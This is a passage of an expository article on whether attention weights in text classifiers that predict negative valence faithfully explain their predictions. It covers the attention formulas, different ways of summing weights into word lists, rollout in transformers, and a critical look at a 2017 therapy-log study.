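# Attention weights as explanations in text classifiers that predict negative valence

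## Valence, text classifiers and what an explanation must show

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as positive and negative. Some classifiers also give each word an attention weight, which is a share of a fixed total and sets how much the word counts in the summary the program uses to predict the category. The weights are easy to print beside a text, and researchers often read them as reasons for the prediction. If a classifier labels a diary entry negative and gives the largest share to "worried", then "worried" looks like the cause of the label. In *Hashtag Healthcare*, Shickel, Heesacker and colleagues (2017) added up such weights over therapy logs, the short texts that users of an online therapy programme write about thoughts, feelings or activities. The resulting list was dominated by words of worry, anxiety and negation. What a therapist could learn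 from such a list depends on what the classifier predicts and on whether the weights are closely related to the prediction.

### Valence and its neighbours

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and negative valence is the unpleasant side. The notion comes from rating studies. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues asked people to place words on scales such as good–bad and strong–weak. As Mohammad recounts in *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), a survey of the field, good versus bad was the most prominent dimension of the ratings. James Russell later studied emotion words and got a similar result, with valence alongside arousal (how calm or excited a feeling is) and dominance (how much in control the person feels).

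Negative valence is a broad category. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) reprints the instructions from a large 2013 word-rating study, in which people rated how they felt while reading each word on a scale from 1 (happy) to 9 (unhappy). The unhappy end included annoyance, melancholy, despair and boredom. A classifier for negative valence can therefore give the same label to text that expresses boredom and text that expresses despair.

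It also matters whose feeling the label describes and how it was measured. Mohammad's example sentence "Another Monday, and another week working my tail off" expresses frustration without one openly negative word, and most readers would rate it as unpleasant. The writer might report a different feeling, since she may have been joking or rather proud of the hours. A symptom questionnaire would give a score for her recent state, covering sleep and appetite as well as mood. A diagnosis would require a clinician. Expressed feeling is the easiest of the four to collect because any reader can judge it, so researchers often use it as a substitute for the others.

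The valence of a text can differ from what its writer feels. If Sarah says that a war has created a refugee crisis, she is describing a terrible event, but she may be a newsreader. Mohammad points out that developers have to decide in advance whether to count her as sad. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) describes this as the difference between a private state and the attempt to share it.

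Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, measured the gap between writers' own emotion labels and those given by others. They had 123 social media users upload 729 of their own posts and label the emotions in each, using a list of 27 plus "neutral". Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts from the same list. Agreement with the writers ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The models agreed with the writers more than the human readers did on most emotions. Readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race agreed with the writer more than other readers did.

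Valence alone should be easier to predict than twenty-seven emotions. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested two text models on spoken monologues whose speakers had rated their own valence immediately afterwards. The models had been trained on outside observers' ratings of podcasts. Their agreement with observers of the monologues was 0.62 and 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with the speakers' own ratings was 0.32 and 0.31, about half as high.

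A more hopeful result in the same work is that a language model's agreement on valence rose as high as 0.8 when the content mattered a great deal to the speaker. Therapy logs are presumably full of such content, but the data included none, and the same model had also sorted the monologues by how much they mattered.

The link between valence and symptoms is looser still, and its strength depends on whether one compares different clients or the same client at different times. Vartiainen, Hull and Nook (2026), in *The valence of client and therapist language reflects symptom changes*, scored the messages of 6,229 clients of Talkspace, a messaging-based therapy platform, with 13 measures of valence and compared the scores with questionnaires for depression and anxiety. Clients whose language was more negative than other clients' had more symptoms under all 13 measures, with standardised coefficients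 of roughly −0.2 to −0.4 (0.3 is a medium effect by the paper's standard). When a client's language was more negative than usual for that client, symptom scores were only slightly higher, and no coefficient was stronger than −0.09. Vartiainen and colleagues conclude that valence can serve as a marker of progress in therapy. These results seem to support that conclusion for large groups, but much less for a therapist judging whether one client is worse this month than last.

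In *The association of transformer-based sentiment analysis with symptom distress and deterioration*, Faust, Awad and colleagues (2026) analyzed speech instead of messages. They averaged the valence of what the client said in each of 751 recorded sessions with 94 clients, and compared the averages with a distress questionnaire that clients filled in before each session. As one would expect, the correlation was strongest for the parts of the questionnaire that concern pleasant or unpleasant feeling.

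A symptom score is not a diagnosis. The PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, has nine items worth 0 to 3 points each, and screeners usually treat a total of 10 or more as positive. Köse, Petzold and colleagues (2025) explain in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* that such a score cannot separate major depression from other medical or psychological conditions with the same symptoms. The reference standard in research is an interview in which a trained diagnostician can ask further questions and rule out alternatives. At a cutoff of 10, the questionnaire flags 85% of people with major depression and 15% of people without it. If 84 of 1,000 adults have the disorder (the US share that Köse and colleagues cite), it flags about 71 of the 84 and about 137 of the remaining 916, so about two in three of the people it flags do not have major depression.

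The diagnostic criteria can also change. In the US they are set out in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, and the American Psychiatric Association is planning the manual's next revision, as WBHM's *It’s the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* reported in 2026.

The Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), a psychiatric research framework from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), uses "negative valence systems" for a broader domain of responses to threat, loss and blocked reward. NIMH's *Definitions of the RDoC Domains and Constructs* divides this domain into five constructs. Researchers study it through genes, brain circuits and behaviour as well as self-report, so a negative label on a text is at most a small piece of evidence about it.

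### What a text classifier does

A neural classifier computes with numbers, so it first replaces each word, such as "worried", with a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, describe the usual next steps. An encoder turns each word's vector into a hidden state, a new vector that also reflects the surrounding words. The network then averages the hidden states into a single context vector, giving some words more weight than others. A last layer converts the context vector into one probability per class, say 0.91 for negative and 0.09 for positive.

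Training determines all the network's settings. People label a collection of texts, and the network starts with more or less arbitrary settings and produces probabilities for those texts. An algorithm then slightly adjusts every setting in the direction that would have made the human label more probable, and repeats this many times over the collection. The network learns only to match the labels, so if outside readers supplied them, its output estimates what such readers would call the text, not the writer's mood.

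Two kinds of encoder matter for the history of attention-based word lists. A recurrent network processes the words in order and carries a running summary from each word to the next, so "good" after "not" gets a different hidden state from "good" on its own. A transformer, introduced in 2017, relates all the words of a text to one another directly, over many layers. Faust and colleagues compiled accuracy results for classifying sentences as positive or negative: 72% for a word list with hand-written rules, 84.9% for a recurrent network, and 93.1% for a transformer from 2019. Large language models, which are also transformers, can now do the task from a plain instruction with no labelled examples. In the monologue study, one of them matched the purpose-trained text models at predicting speakers' own ratings of valence.

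The word "attention" has two meanings here. Transformers use attention inside their layers to pass information between words. The word lists use attention weights in a narrower sense, where a weight is the non-negative share that a word receives when the network averages its hidden states. Those hidden states can come from either kind of encoder.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

A probability of 0.91 does not show why a classifier made its prediction. *Illuminating the Black Box* (Sheu, 2020), a review for psychiatric researchers, gives several reasons to want an explanation. If a program rates a patient as a high suicide risk, both patient and clinician will want to know why. Many psychiatric decisions also depend on preferences, such as which side effects a patient would rather live with, and a clinician can only adapt the use of a prediction to those preferences if the clinician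 knows what it is based on. Explanations may also be of scientific interest, since the features a network relies on could point to something nobody had noticed.

The most practical reason is that networks can predict well from features that have no clinical meaning, because training favors any feature that helps reproduce the labels. A depression classifier may therefore do well on the clinic's own data and badly on data from elsewhere. Sheu argues that seeing the reasons for its predictions would help an expert judge when to trust it. Highlighted words seem the natural way to present these reasons because they are short, need no mathematics, and let a clinician check them against the text in seconds.

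A highlight can satisfy the clinician even when it misrepresents how the classifier worked. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (NLP is natural language processing), Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for separating plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the classifier used. An explanation can have either property without the other.

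Suppose that people who feel bad tend to write longer logs, and a classifier has learned to label any log of more than sixty words negative and all others positive. Its display highlights a word or two in each log, and in a long entry about an exam it highlights "worry". A therapist would probably accept both the label and the highlight. But striking out "worry" doesn't change the label, because the log is still longer than sixty words. Padding a cheerful log past sixty words with details of a picnic changes its label to negative, and the classifier gives a positive label to a log containing only "I can't go on like this". The highlight on "worry" is plausible but unfaithful, and the therapist can't tell this from the display.

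This can happen without anyone rigging the display, because a recurrent network can keep a rough count of words as it reads. The hidden state at "worry" may therefore carry both the meaning of the word and the length of the text so far. A large attention weight on "worry" could then pass the length on to the last layer.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a decision depends on it. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows the program's actual reasoning. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

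Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the classifier well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanation does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a display that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the output when punctuation was highlighted, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had no connection with how the classifier reached its output. A psychologist who sees "worried" and "anxious" near the top of a list of words from therapy logs will agree that the list looks right, but most people would have guessed those words before anyone trained a network, so that agreement is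 evidence only of plausibility.

Attention had a reputation for being inherently interpretable, since the weights are part of the computation and don't have to be reconstructed afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg treat that as a claim that needs testing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so every method would fail a strict yes-or-no standard. They propose instead asking how faithful an explanation is for a given task and kind of input. A highlight might be faithful enough for one-sentence logs but poor for long ones.

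Researchers still have no agreed way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes it as an open validation problem because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly. They rely on indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree across tasks and models.

An attention-based word list, made by adding up the weights over a set of texts, therefore shows which words receive the most weight. Testing whether the weights also show what drove the prediction requires experiments on the classifier, such as changing the weights or the words and recording what happens to the predicted class.

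## How attention weights are computed and summed into a word list

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, described the attention layer that Shickel and colleagues adapted for their therapy-log classifier. Yang's team used it to predict star ratings from reviews and topics from online questions. The network's formulas determine each word's weight, but the researcher chooses how to add the weights up into a word list, and different ways of counting can reverse the ranking.

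### From hidden states to class probabilities

In this kind of recurrent classifier, two networks process the text, one from first word to last and the other from last to first. Each produces a vector at every word (50 numbers long in Yang and colleagues' version). The hidden state h_i is the two vectors for the word at position i joined end to end, so it reflects the words on both sides.

The attention layer first transforms each hidden state:

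u_i = tanh(W h_i + b)

W is a matrix and b is a vector, and training sets the numbers in both. The function tanh squeezes every entry of the result into the range from −1 to 1. The layer then compares u_i with another learned vector, v, by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The result is a single number, the word's score, written u_i · v. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

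a_i = exp(u_i · v) / Σ_j exp(u_j · v)

Here exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and the sum runs over every position j in the text. The weights are therefore always positive and add up to one. The context vector c is the average of the hidden states under these weights:

c = Σ_i a_i h_i

Finally, the last layer computes the class probabilities p:

p = softmax(W_c c + b_c)

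W_c and b_c are also learned. W_c is a matrix with a row for each class, and b_c is a vector with an entry for each class. Shickel and colleagues used four classes: positive, negative, both, and neither. Yang and colleagues called v the "context vector", but later papers generally use that name for c.

Suppose the log is "i felt very worried" and the four scores are 0.2, 0.1, 0.9 and 2.0. Their exponentials are about 1.22, 1.11, 2.46 and 7.39, which add up to 12.18. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.10, 0.09, 0.20 and 0.61. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to all four would not change the weights. Raising one word's score by 1 multiplies its weight relative to the other words by about 2.7.

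The vector v is the same for every text and every class, and the network computes the weights before it computes any class probability. The word "worried" could therefore have a weight of 0.61 whether it raises or lowers the probability of "negative".

If every entry of v were zero, all the scores would be equal and every word would get the same weight. Yang and colleagues trained an equivalent version of their network and compared it with one that learned its weights. On Yelp reviews from 2013, accuracy was 67.0% with equal weights and 68.2% with learned ones. On Amazon reviews, it was 62.9% with equal weights and 63.6% with learned ones. Learned weights gave higher accuracy on all six datasets, but by less than two percentage points each time, so most of the network's accuracy didn't depend on them.

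Their network also had a second attention layer, which weighted sentences. In a two-level network, the word weights add up to one within each sentence, not across the whole text. If a word has a weight of 0.9 in its sentence and the sentence has a weight of 0.05 in the document, the word's weight in the document is only 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. Adding up the word weights alone overstates this word's share of the document's attention.

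The same word can get very different weights in different texts. When Yang and colleagues plotted the weights of "good" in Yelp reviews, they found mostly low values in one-star reviews and higher values as the rating rose. "Bad" showed the opposite trend. A word list has to reduce this spread to one number per word.

### Sum, mean and relative weight

To make a word list, a researcher runs the trained classifier on texts it was not trained on and records each text's predicted class and attention weights. The researcher then groups the texts by predicted class, adds up each word's weights across each group, and sorts the words by this total, called summed attention. Grouping by predicted class makes sense if the aim is to describe the classifier, although the negative group will include some texts that human readers did not label negative.

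A word's sum is its number of occurrences times its mean weight, so a word can get to the top of the list just by being common. Take three words from an invented set of negative logs:

| Word | Occurrences | Mean weight | Summed attention | Rank by sum | Rank by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | 100 | 0.06 | 6.0 | 1 | 3 |
| worry | 8 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 2 | 2 |
| dread | 1 | 0.70 | 0.7 | 3 | 1 |

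The two rankings are exact opposites, although they come from the same classifier and the same texts.

The sum measures the total attention each word received across the whole group. This is reasonable for describing the group, but it is a poor guide to which words the classifier weights heavily, because a frequent word can have a high total even if each occurrence gets little attention. People who write about themselves, for example, use "i" all the time. In the therapy-log study, "i", "the" and "was" were all among the thirteen words listed for positive logs.

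The mean removes the effect of frequency, but it is unreliable for rare words. In the example, "dread" comes first because of one log. If that log had contained only the word "dread", its weight would have been 1 whatever its score, because a softmax over one word always gives 1. Requiring a minimum number of occurrences, say ten, removes the worst of these cases, but it also removes any rare word that matters. Printing the count beside the mean helps readers judge for themselves.

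Text length also affects the weights. If a network weighted all words equally, each would get one divided by the number of words, which is 0.25 in a four-word text and 0.10 in a ten-word text. A weight of 0.25 on "worry" is therefore equal to the uniform share in the four-word text, but two and a half times the uniform share in the ten-word text. Multiplying a weight by the number of words in its text gives the relative weight, where 1 means the uniform share. If all the logs behind the table had ten words, the mean relative weight would be 0.6 for "i", 5 for "worry" and 7 for "dread". The word "i" would then top the list by sum even though its mean weight would be below the uniform share.

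Relative weight doesn't entirely remove the effect of text length. If "i felt very worried" gains six more words, each with a score of 0.2, and the original scores stay the same, the weight of "worried" falls from 0.61 to 0.38, but its relative weight rises from 2.4 to 3.8. A relative weight can never exceed the number of words in the text, so longer texts allow higher values. Comparing texts of similar length is probably the safest option.

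Text length also affects the sum, because each text adds a total attention weight of one to its group, regardless of length. The average weight per word is therefore 0.25 in a four-word log and 0.01 in a hundred-word log. When logs vary in length, the sum favours the vocabulary of people who write briefly.

### Why a list for one class needs the others beside it

A word that ranks high on the negative list may also rank high on the others. "Not" appears in three of the four class lists that Shickel and colleagues published, with a value of 389.3 for negative logs, 14.7 for positive logs and 21.6 for logs that were neither. These values are in ten-thousandths of all the attention in the test set. Each log's attention sums to one, so the total equals the number of logs. The researchers divided every column by this total, so the values are not adjusted for the size of each class.

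The word "not" received about four times as large a share of the attention in logs labelled negative as in logs labelled positive (about 6.7% against 1.6%). The unadjusted figures differ by a factor of 26 because they also reflect how many logs received each label. The classifier labelled roughly 58% of the logs negative and 9% positive, as estimated from its published precision (the share of its negative labels that were right) and recall (the share of truly negative logs that it caught).

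A word's share of the attention within one class is its summed attention weight in that class divided by the number of texts in the class. Printing the shares for all classes side by side helps a reader tell words typical of negative logs from words that get a lot of weight in every class.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect the lists to overlap. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) analyses a simple classifier with one attention layer and two classes. It gives each word a signed frequency, which is the number of times the word occurs in texts with one label minus the number of times it occurs in texts with the other. After training, attention selects words with large signed frequencies, whether positive or negative. Such a classifier could therefore give "calm" a large weight in a log it labels negative, because "calm" is informative about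 the labels in general. Practical networks have more layers and use context, so the result may apply to them only loosely.

### What changes in a transformer

A recurrent classifier with an attention layer has one weight per word, but a transformer has many more, and none is obviously the right one to list.

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined the attention weights inside BERT, an early and widely used transformer. BERT splits a text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and adds a classification marker at the start and a separator marker at the end. Each layer gives every token a new vector, built from a weighted average of "value" vectors, one for each token in the text. The network computes the weights with a softmax, as in the recurrent case, but instead of using one fixed vector v, it compares each token's own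 "query" vector with a "key" vector for every token.

One such set of weights is called a head. The version of BERT that Clark and colleagues studied has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, or 144 in all. A ten-word log with its two markers makes at least 12 tokens, and each head has a weight for every pair of them, so there are at least 20,736 weights, compared with ten in the recurrent classifier. The usual shortcut is to use only the last layer's weights from the classification marker to the other tokens, averaged over the heads, because the class prediction uses the marker's final vector.

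Much of the attention weight in a transformer falls on tokens that carry no content. Clark and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and found that over half the attention in layers 6 to 10 fell on the separator marker. Most passages were 128 tokens long and contained two separators, so a uniform share would have been about 1/64. From layer 5 onwards, changing the attention to the separator had very little effect on BERT's output. Clark and colleagues suggest that a head puts its weight on the separator when its function does not apply, since the weights must still add up to one.

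Building a word list requires deciding how to handle markers such as the separator. Leaving them out and rescaling the remaining weights, the obvious choice, increases word weights more in some texts than in others. If the separator receives 0.6 of the weight in one log and 0.2 in another, rescaling multiplies the word weights by 2.5 in the first log and by 1.25 in the second.

BERT has a limited vocabulary and breaks unfamiliar words into pieces, so the weights of those pieces also have to be combined. This happened to about 8% of the words in one dataset used by Clark and colleagues, who added up the weights that a word's pieces received and averaged the weights that the pieces gave to other words. The weights each word gives therefore still sum to one. If "overwhelmed" were split into three pieces with weights of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05, the word would get 0.30. But a word in three pieces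 would also get three times the usual share under uniform weights, so its relative weight should allow for that. Otherwise rare and misspelled words, which are the most likely to be split, will look more important than they are.

### Attention rollout

In the later layers, the vector at the position of "worried" combines information from many tokens, so a weight on that position is not a weight on the word itself. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, a method for tracing the weights back to the input.

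The method starts by averaging the heads in each layer, which gives one table of weights per layer, W_l for layer l. Each row of the table belongs to one token and holds the weights that this token gives to all the others. Transformers also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so that part of each token's vector skips the attention step. Abnar and Zuidema represent this by mixing the weights half and half with the identity matrix I, in which every token gives all its weight to itself:

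A_l = 0.5 W_l + 0.5 I

The rollout R is the matrix product of these tables over all L layers, with the last layer on the left:

R = A_L × … × A_2 × A_1

The classification marker's row of R has one score per input token, and the scores in each row add up to one.

A case with two layers and two tokens, the marker and "worried", illustrates the multiplication. In layer 1, the marker gives 0.4 to itself and 0.6 to "worried", while "worried" gives 0.2 to the marker and 0.8 to itself. In layer 2, the marker gives 0.2 to itself and 0.8 to "worried". After the half-and-half mixing, the layer 1 weights are 0.3 for the marker on "worried" and 0.9 for "worried" on itself. The marker's layer 2 weights are 0.4 on "worried" and 0.6 on itself. Two paths connect "worried" to the marker's final vector. The first stays at "worried" in layer 1 and moves to the marker in layer 2, which gives 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.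 The second moves to the marker in layer 1 and stays there in layer 2, which gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The rollout score of "worried" is their sum, 0.54, compared with a raw last-layer weight of 0.8.

Abnar and Zuidema tested the method on a small transformer that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a blank and measured the change in the predicted probability. Across 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the last-layer weights and 0.71 for the rollout scores. The improvement was much smaller for sentiment. On a compact version of BERT trained to classify film reviews, they compared the scores with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input. Over 100 examples, the correlation was 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout.

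Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, note that rollout omits the value vectors, the step that combines the heads' outputs, the normalisation steps, and the feed-forward layers, which transform each token's vector separately after the attention step. A token with a large weight but a value vector close to zero contributes almost nothing, yet rollout would still give it a high score.

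Biccari and colleagues also show that a high score may come partly from the multiplication itself. Repeatedly multiplying tables of this kind tends to make the rows more alike, and once they are nearly identical, every token draws on the inputs in almost the same proportions. In their transformers, which predicted people's age from metabolic measurements, the rows became more alike with depth. They note that this convergence alone is not evidence that a network has learned anything. They rank the inputs by column sums of the rollout table, averaged over a dataset, which is similar to summing attention. But they say explicitly that the ranking describes how attention spreads and does not explain the prediction.

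In large language models, the convergence can produce a word list that contains hardly any words. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* that rollout put nearly all the weight on a few unimportant tokens, such as the marker that opens the text, and that the pattern was much the same for different texts. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) had warned of a similar problem in models that read only from left to right, and advised correcting for it before using rollout on them. In these models, later tokens can draw on earlier ones but not the reverse, so early tokens collect more weight.

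### Layer-wise Attention Tracing

Wu, Nguyen and Ong (2020), in *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis*, developed a similar method, Layer-wise Attention Tracing, for sentiment and valence. Their classifier had a transformer encoder with six layers of eight heads each. An attention layer like those in recurrent classifiers then averaged the encoder's final vectors into a context vector. The method starts with one unit of attention at the context vector and passes it down through the layers.

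At the top, each position i receives its weight a_i from the final attention layer, and every head starts with the same amounts. Write T(l, i) for the amount that reaches position i at layer l within one head, and w(l, j, i) for the weight that position j gives to position i in that head. The amount then passes down one layer at a time:

T(l, i) = Σ_j w(l, j, i) × T(l+1, j)

The method divides each position's amount among the positions it drew on in the layer below, in proportion to the attention weights. When the recursion reaches the first layer, the method adds up each position's amounts over the eight heads to get the word's score. A final softmax makes the scores in a text add up to one.

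Wu and colleagues deliberately leave out the feed-forward layers and the residual connections, and they use only the attention weights, not the value vectors that the weights multiply. They write that Abnar and Zuidema made the same assumptions, which is not quite right because rollout includes the residual connections through the identity matrix. In the two-token case above, if there is a single head and the whole unit starts at the marker, tracing without residual connections gives "worried" 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76 before the final softmax, where rollout gave 0.54.

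The recursion also keeps the heads separate in every layer, so the amount in head 3 of one layer goes only to head 3 of the layer below. In the network itself, each layer combines the outputs of all its heads before passing them on. Rollout averages the heads first instead of following each one, but the average hides any differences between them.

The final softmax changes the proportions between word scores. Each of the eight heads distributes one unit of attention, so the scores in a text add up to eight before this step. Softmax depends on the difference between scores, not their ratio, so if one word has 0.8 and another has 0.4, the ratio between them falls from 2 to about 1.5. Dividing each score by eight would have kept the proportions.

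To get a word list, Wu and colleagues ranked words by their mean score over all occurrences in the test texts. Shickel and colleagues ranked by the sum, so the two studies' lists are not directly comparable. Wu and colleagues then compared their scores with human ratings of the words' valence.

### Procedures in work of 2025 and 2026

*Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* (2026) still uses the recurrent design, here to classify reviews of video games. Its formulas are almost the same as those of Yang and colleagues, except that it applies the softmax directly to u_i, without a separate vector v. For this to give one weight per word, u_i must be a single number, and tanh keeps it between −1 and 1. The largest weight in a text can then be at most about 7.4 times the smallest, so no word in a 100-word review could get a weight above about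 0.07. A small change in the formula can therefore flatten the weights considerably, which is another reason to be careful when comparing word lists from different classifiers.

*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) justifies staying with recurrent encoders by reporting that preliminary experiments on models like BERT offered little hope of finding a single layer or head whose attention weights would look convincing to people.

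Researchers also use attention to explain predictions about mental health. *DepressionX* (Ibrahimov, Anwar and Yuan, 2025) estimates the severity of depression from social media posts on a four-level scale and presents the attention values of words and sentences as part of the explanation. *AttentionDep* (Ibrahimov, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) uses a recurrent encoder followed by several transformer-style heads, and adds attention over pairs of neighbouring words. Adding pairs is sensible because "pretending happy" means something very different from either word alone. But the weights on pairs also depend on a graph of clinical facts that the network uses, so a high weight on a pair reflects the graph as well as the post.

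Rollout remains a common choice for transformers despite its known limitations. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) used it on a compact BERT model for film-review sentiment and found that it often gave more weight to the classification marker, punctuation and words such as "the" than to words with obvious sentiment. The comparison was small and relied on inspecting examples, but it is consistent with Clark and colleagues' earlier findings about the separator.

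*Learning to Explain* (2026) keeps the weights from each attention head separate instead of averaging them. For each token, it records the weight from the classification marker to the token and the weight from the token back to the marker, in each of the 12 heads of BERT's last layer. A second network then learns which patterns among these 24 numbers correspond to important words.

Another common step is to make the scores depend on the predicted class. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026), a study of image classifiers, notes that rollout gives the same scores for every class, and adds a version that weights attention by gradients for the predicted class. According to the study, plain rollout is still informative for its images because each shows a single labelled object. Plain rollout would be harder to interpret for a therapy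 log that mixes good and bad feelings, because the words behind "positive" and "negative" would share one set of scores.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, put three of these procedures side by side. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a close relative, to detect biased sentences in the news, and scored each word by the marker's last-layer weight, by rollout, and by the last-layer weight times its gradient. The gradient here is the rate at which the class score changes as that weight changes, so a large weight that makes no difference to the output gets a score near zero. (They print the rollout product with the first layer on the left, the reverse of Abnar and Zuidema's order. This may be only a matter of notation, but code that followed it would generally produce different scores.)

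Trained annotators had marked the words that made each sentence biased, and Chen and colleagues measured how well each procedure ranked those words above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across eight versions of the classifiers, the plain last-layer weights scored 0.47 to 0.58, rollout 0.43 to 0.52, and weights times gradients 0.54 to 0.69. These scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness, but even on plausibility the two procedures that use attention alone were close to chance.

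## The therapy-log study that pointed to worry, anxiety and negation

In their 2017 study, Shickel and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a network trained on public tweets could help classify private therapy logs, of which they had only a few thousand. The word list was a by-product, and they gave it one table and a short paragraph, with little detail on how they made it. Anyone checking the list has to rely on the numbers in the table and on other publications about the same therapy programme.

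### The logs and their labels

The logs came from TAO Connect, an online programme that universities offer to students with anxiety, depression or stress. Most sentiment classifiers sort text into positive, negative and neutral. A year earlier, Shickel, Heesacker and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Reflective Sentiment Analysis*, had split the neutral class into "both positive and negative" and "neither positive nor negative". They based this on psychological research which found that pleasant and unpleasant feelings vary somewhat independently, so a person can have a lot of both or little of either. A single scale from negative to positive would put people in both states at the midpoint, although a therapist would presumably want to tell them apart.

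In the 2017 study, the researchers used the same four classes for 3,872 responses. Three psychology graduates labelled each response, and the researchers used the majority label and discarded three-way ties. A typical negative response was "I don't do well at parties, I'm not interesting." Of all responses, 63.5% were negative, 14.3% neither, 11.7% both and 10.4% positive.

Agreement among the three annotators was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.55. The 2016 article has the same agreement figures for 4,021 responses from 342 patients, so the two studies probably share one round of labelling. In the 2016 counts, one annotator chose "neither" 402 times and another chose it 954 times. Some of the labels were clearly debatable. For example, a log whose writer regretted having taken things so seriously was labelled "both", but another reader could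 easily have called it negative.

### The network and its accuracy

The classifier was a bidirectional network of gated recurrent units (GRUs), a kind of recurrent network that learns how much of its running summary to keep at each word. It had a word-level attention layer on top. Shickel and colleagues first trained it on 1.6 million tweets, automatically labelled positive or negative by their emoticons. They then replaced the last layer with one for four classes and continued training on the logs.

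The model kept every layer except the last from its training on tweets, including the attention layer. The parameters that set each word's weight were therefore first trained to tell happy tweets from sad ones. Shickel and colleagues did not report how much training on the therapy logs changed these parameters, so words such as "bad", "great" and "nice" could get part of their weight from the training on tweets.

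The network's accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.75 for a logistic regression on word counts. A program that always answered "negative" would have reached 0.635, because 63.5% of the examples were negative. Given this imbalance, the researchers preferred macro F1, which averages F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) over the four classes with equal weight. Always answering "negative" would give a macro F1 of only about 0.19. Logistic regression scored 0.61 and the network 0.68. The same network without any tweets scored 0.60, so the improvement came from the transfer and not from the recurrent design.

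On negative logs, the network had a precision of 0.92, a recall of 0.84 and an F1 of 0.88. Logistic regression had a slightly lower F1 of 0.86 but missed fewer negative logs, with a recall of 0.91. The network did much worse on the smaller classes. Its precision was 0.61 for "positive" and 0.47 for "both", so annotators had given a different label to more than half of the logs it labelled "both". A word list grouped by predicted class includes words from these mislabelled logs, so only the negative column is based on predictions of which a large majority were correct.

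The reported accuracy may also be somewhat higher than the accuracy on new clients. In 2016 Shickel and colleagues divided training and test data by response, assuming that a patient's responses are independent over time. Patients wrote nearly 12 responses each on average, so most test logs would have had an author whose other logs were in the training data. If a student worries about the same exam in ten training logs, an eleventh is easy to classify. For the 2017 study they report balancing the classes across the five test portions, but they don't mention keeping each patient's logs in one portion.

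### What the table contains

The table gives each word's summed attention in the test logs, in ten-thousandths of the total for all words. One column covers all the logs, and the other four divide them by predicted class. Each column lists thirteen words. "Worried" ranks first in the overall column with 446.1, or about 4.5% of all attention in the test set, followed by "not" (432.3) and "anxious" (310.9).

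Eleven of the 13 words in the negative column are also in the overall column. Five of the 13 are negations: "not", "didnt", "couldnt", "wont" and "cant" (the researchers had stripped the punctuation). Together they total 916, slightly more than the 849 for "worried", "anxious" and "nervous" combined. Adding "stressed" and "overwhelmed" brings the second group to 1,063. The remaining words are "uncomfortable", "bad" and "awkward". The 13 words received an estimated 44% of the attention in the logs labelled negative.

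The other three columns look wrong. Here are the five leading words under each heading, with the heading that would fit them better:

| Printed heading | Leading words and values | Likely heading |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | worried 441.4, not 389.3, anxious 302.0, uncomfortable 254.7, didnt 237.6 | Negative |
| Positive | strangers 17.5, didnt 16.4, not 14.7, situation 13.3, have 9.1 | Neither |
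| Both | better 137.8, fine 56.0, calm 52.7, likeable 50.8, great 43.1 | Positive |
| Neither | but 125.7, down 38.2, tried 31.1, bad 30.7, not 21.6 | Both |

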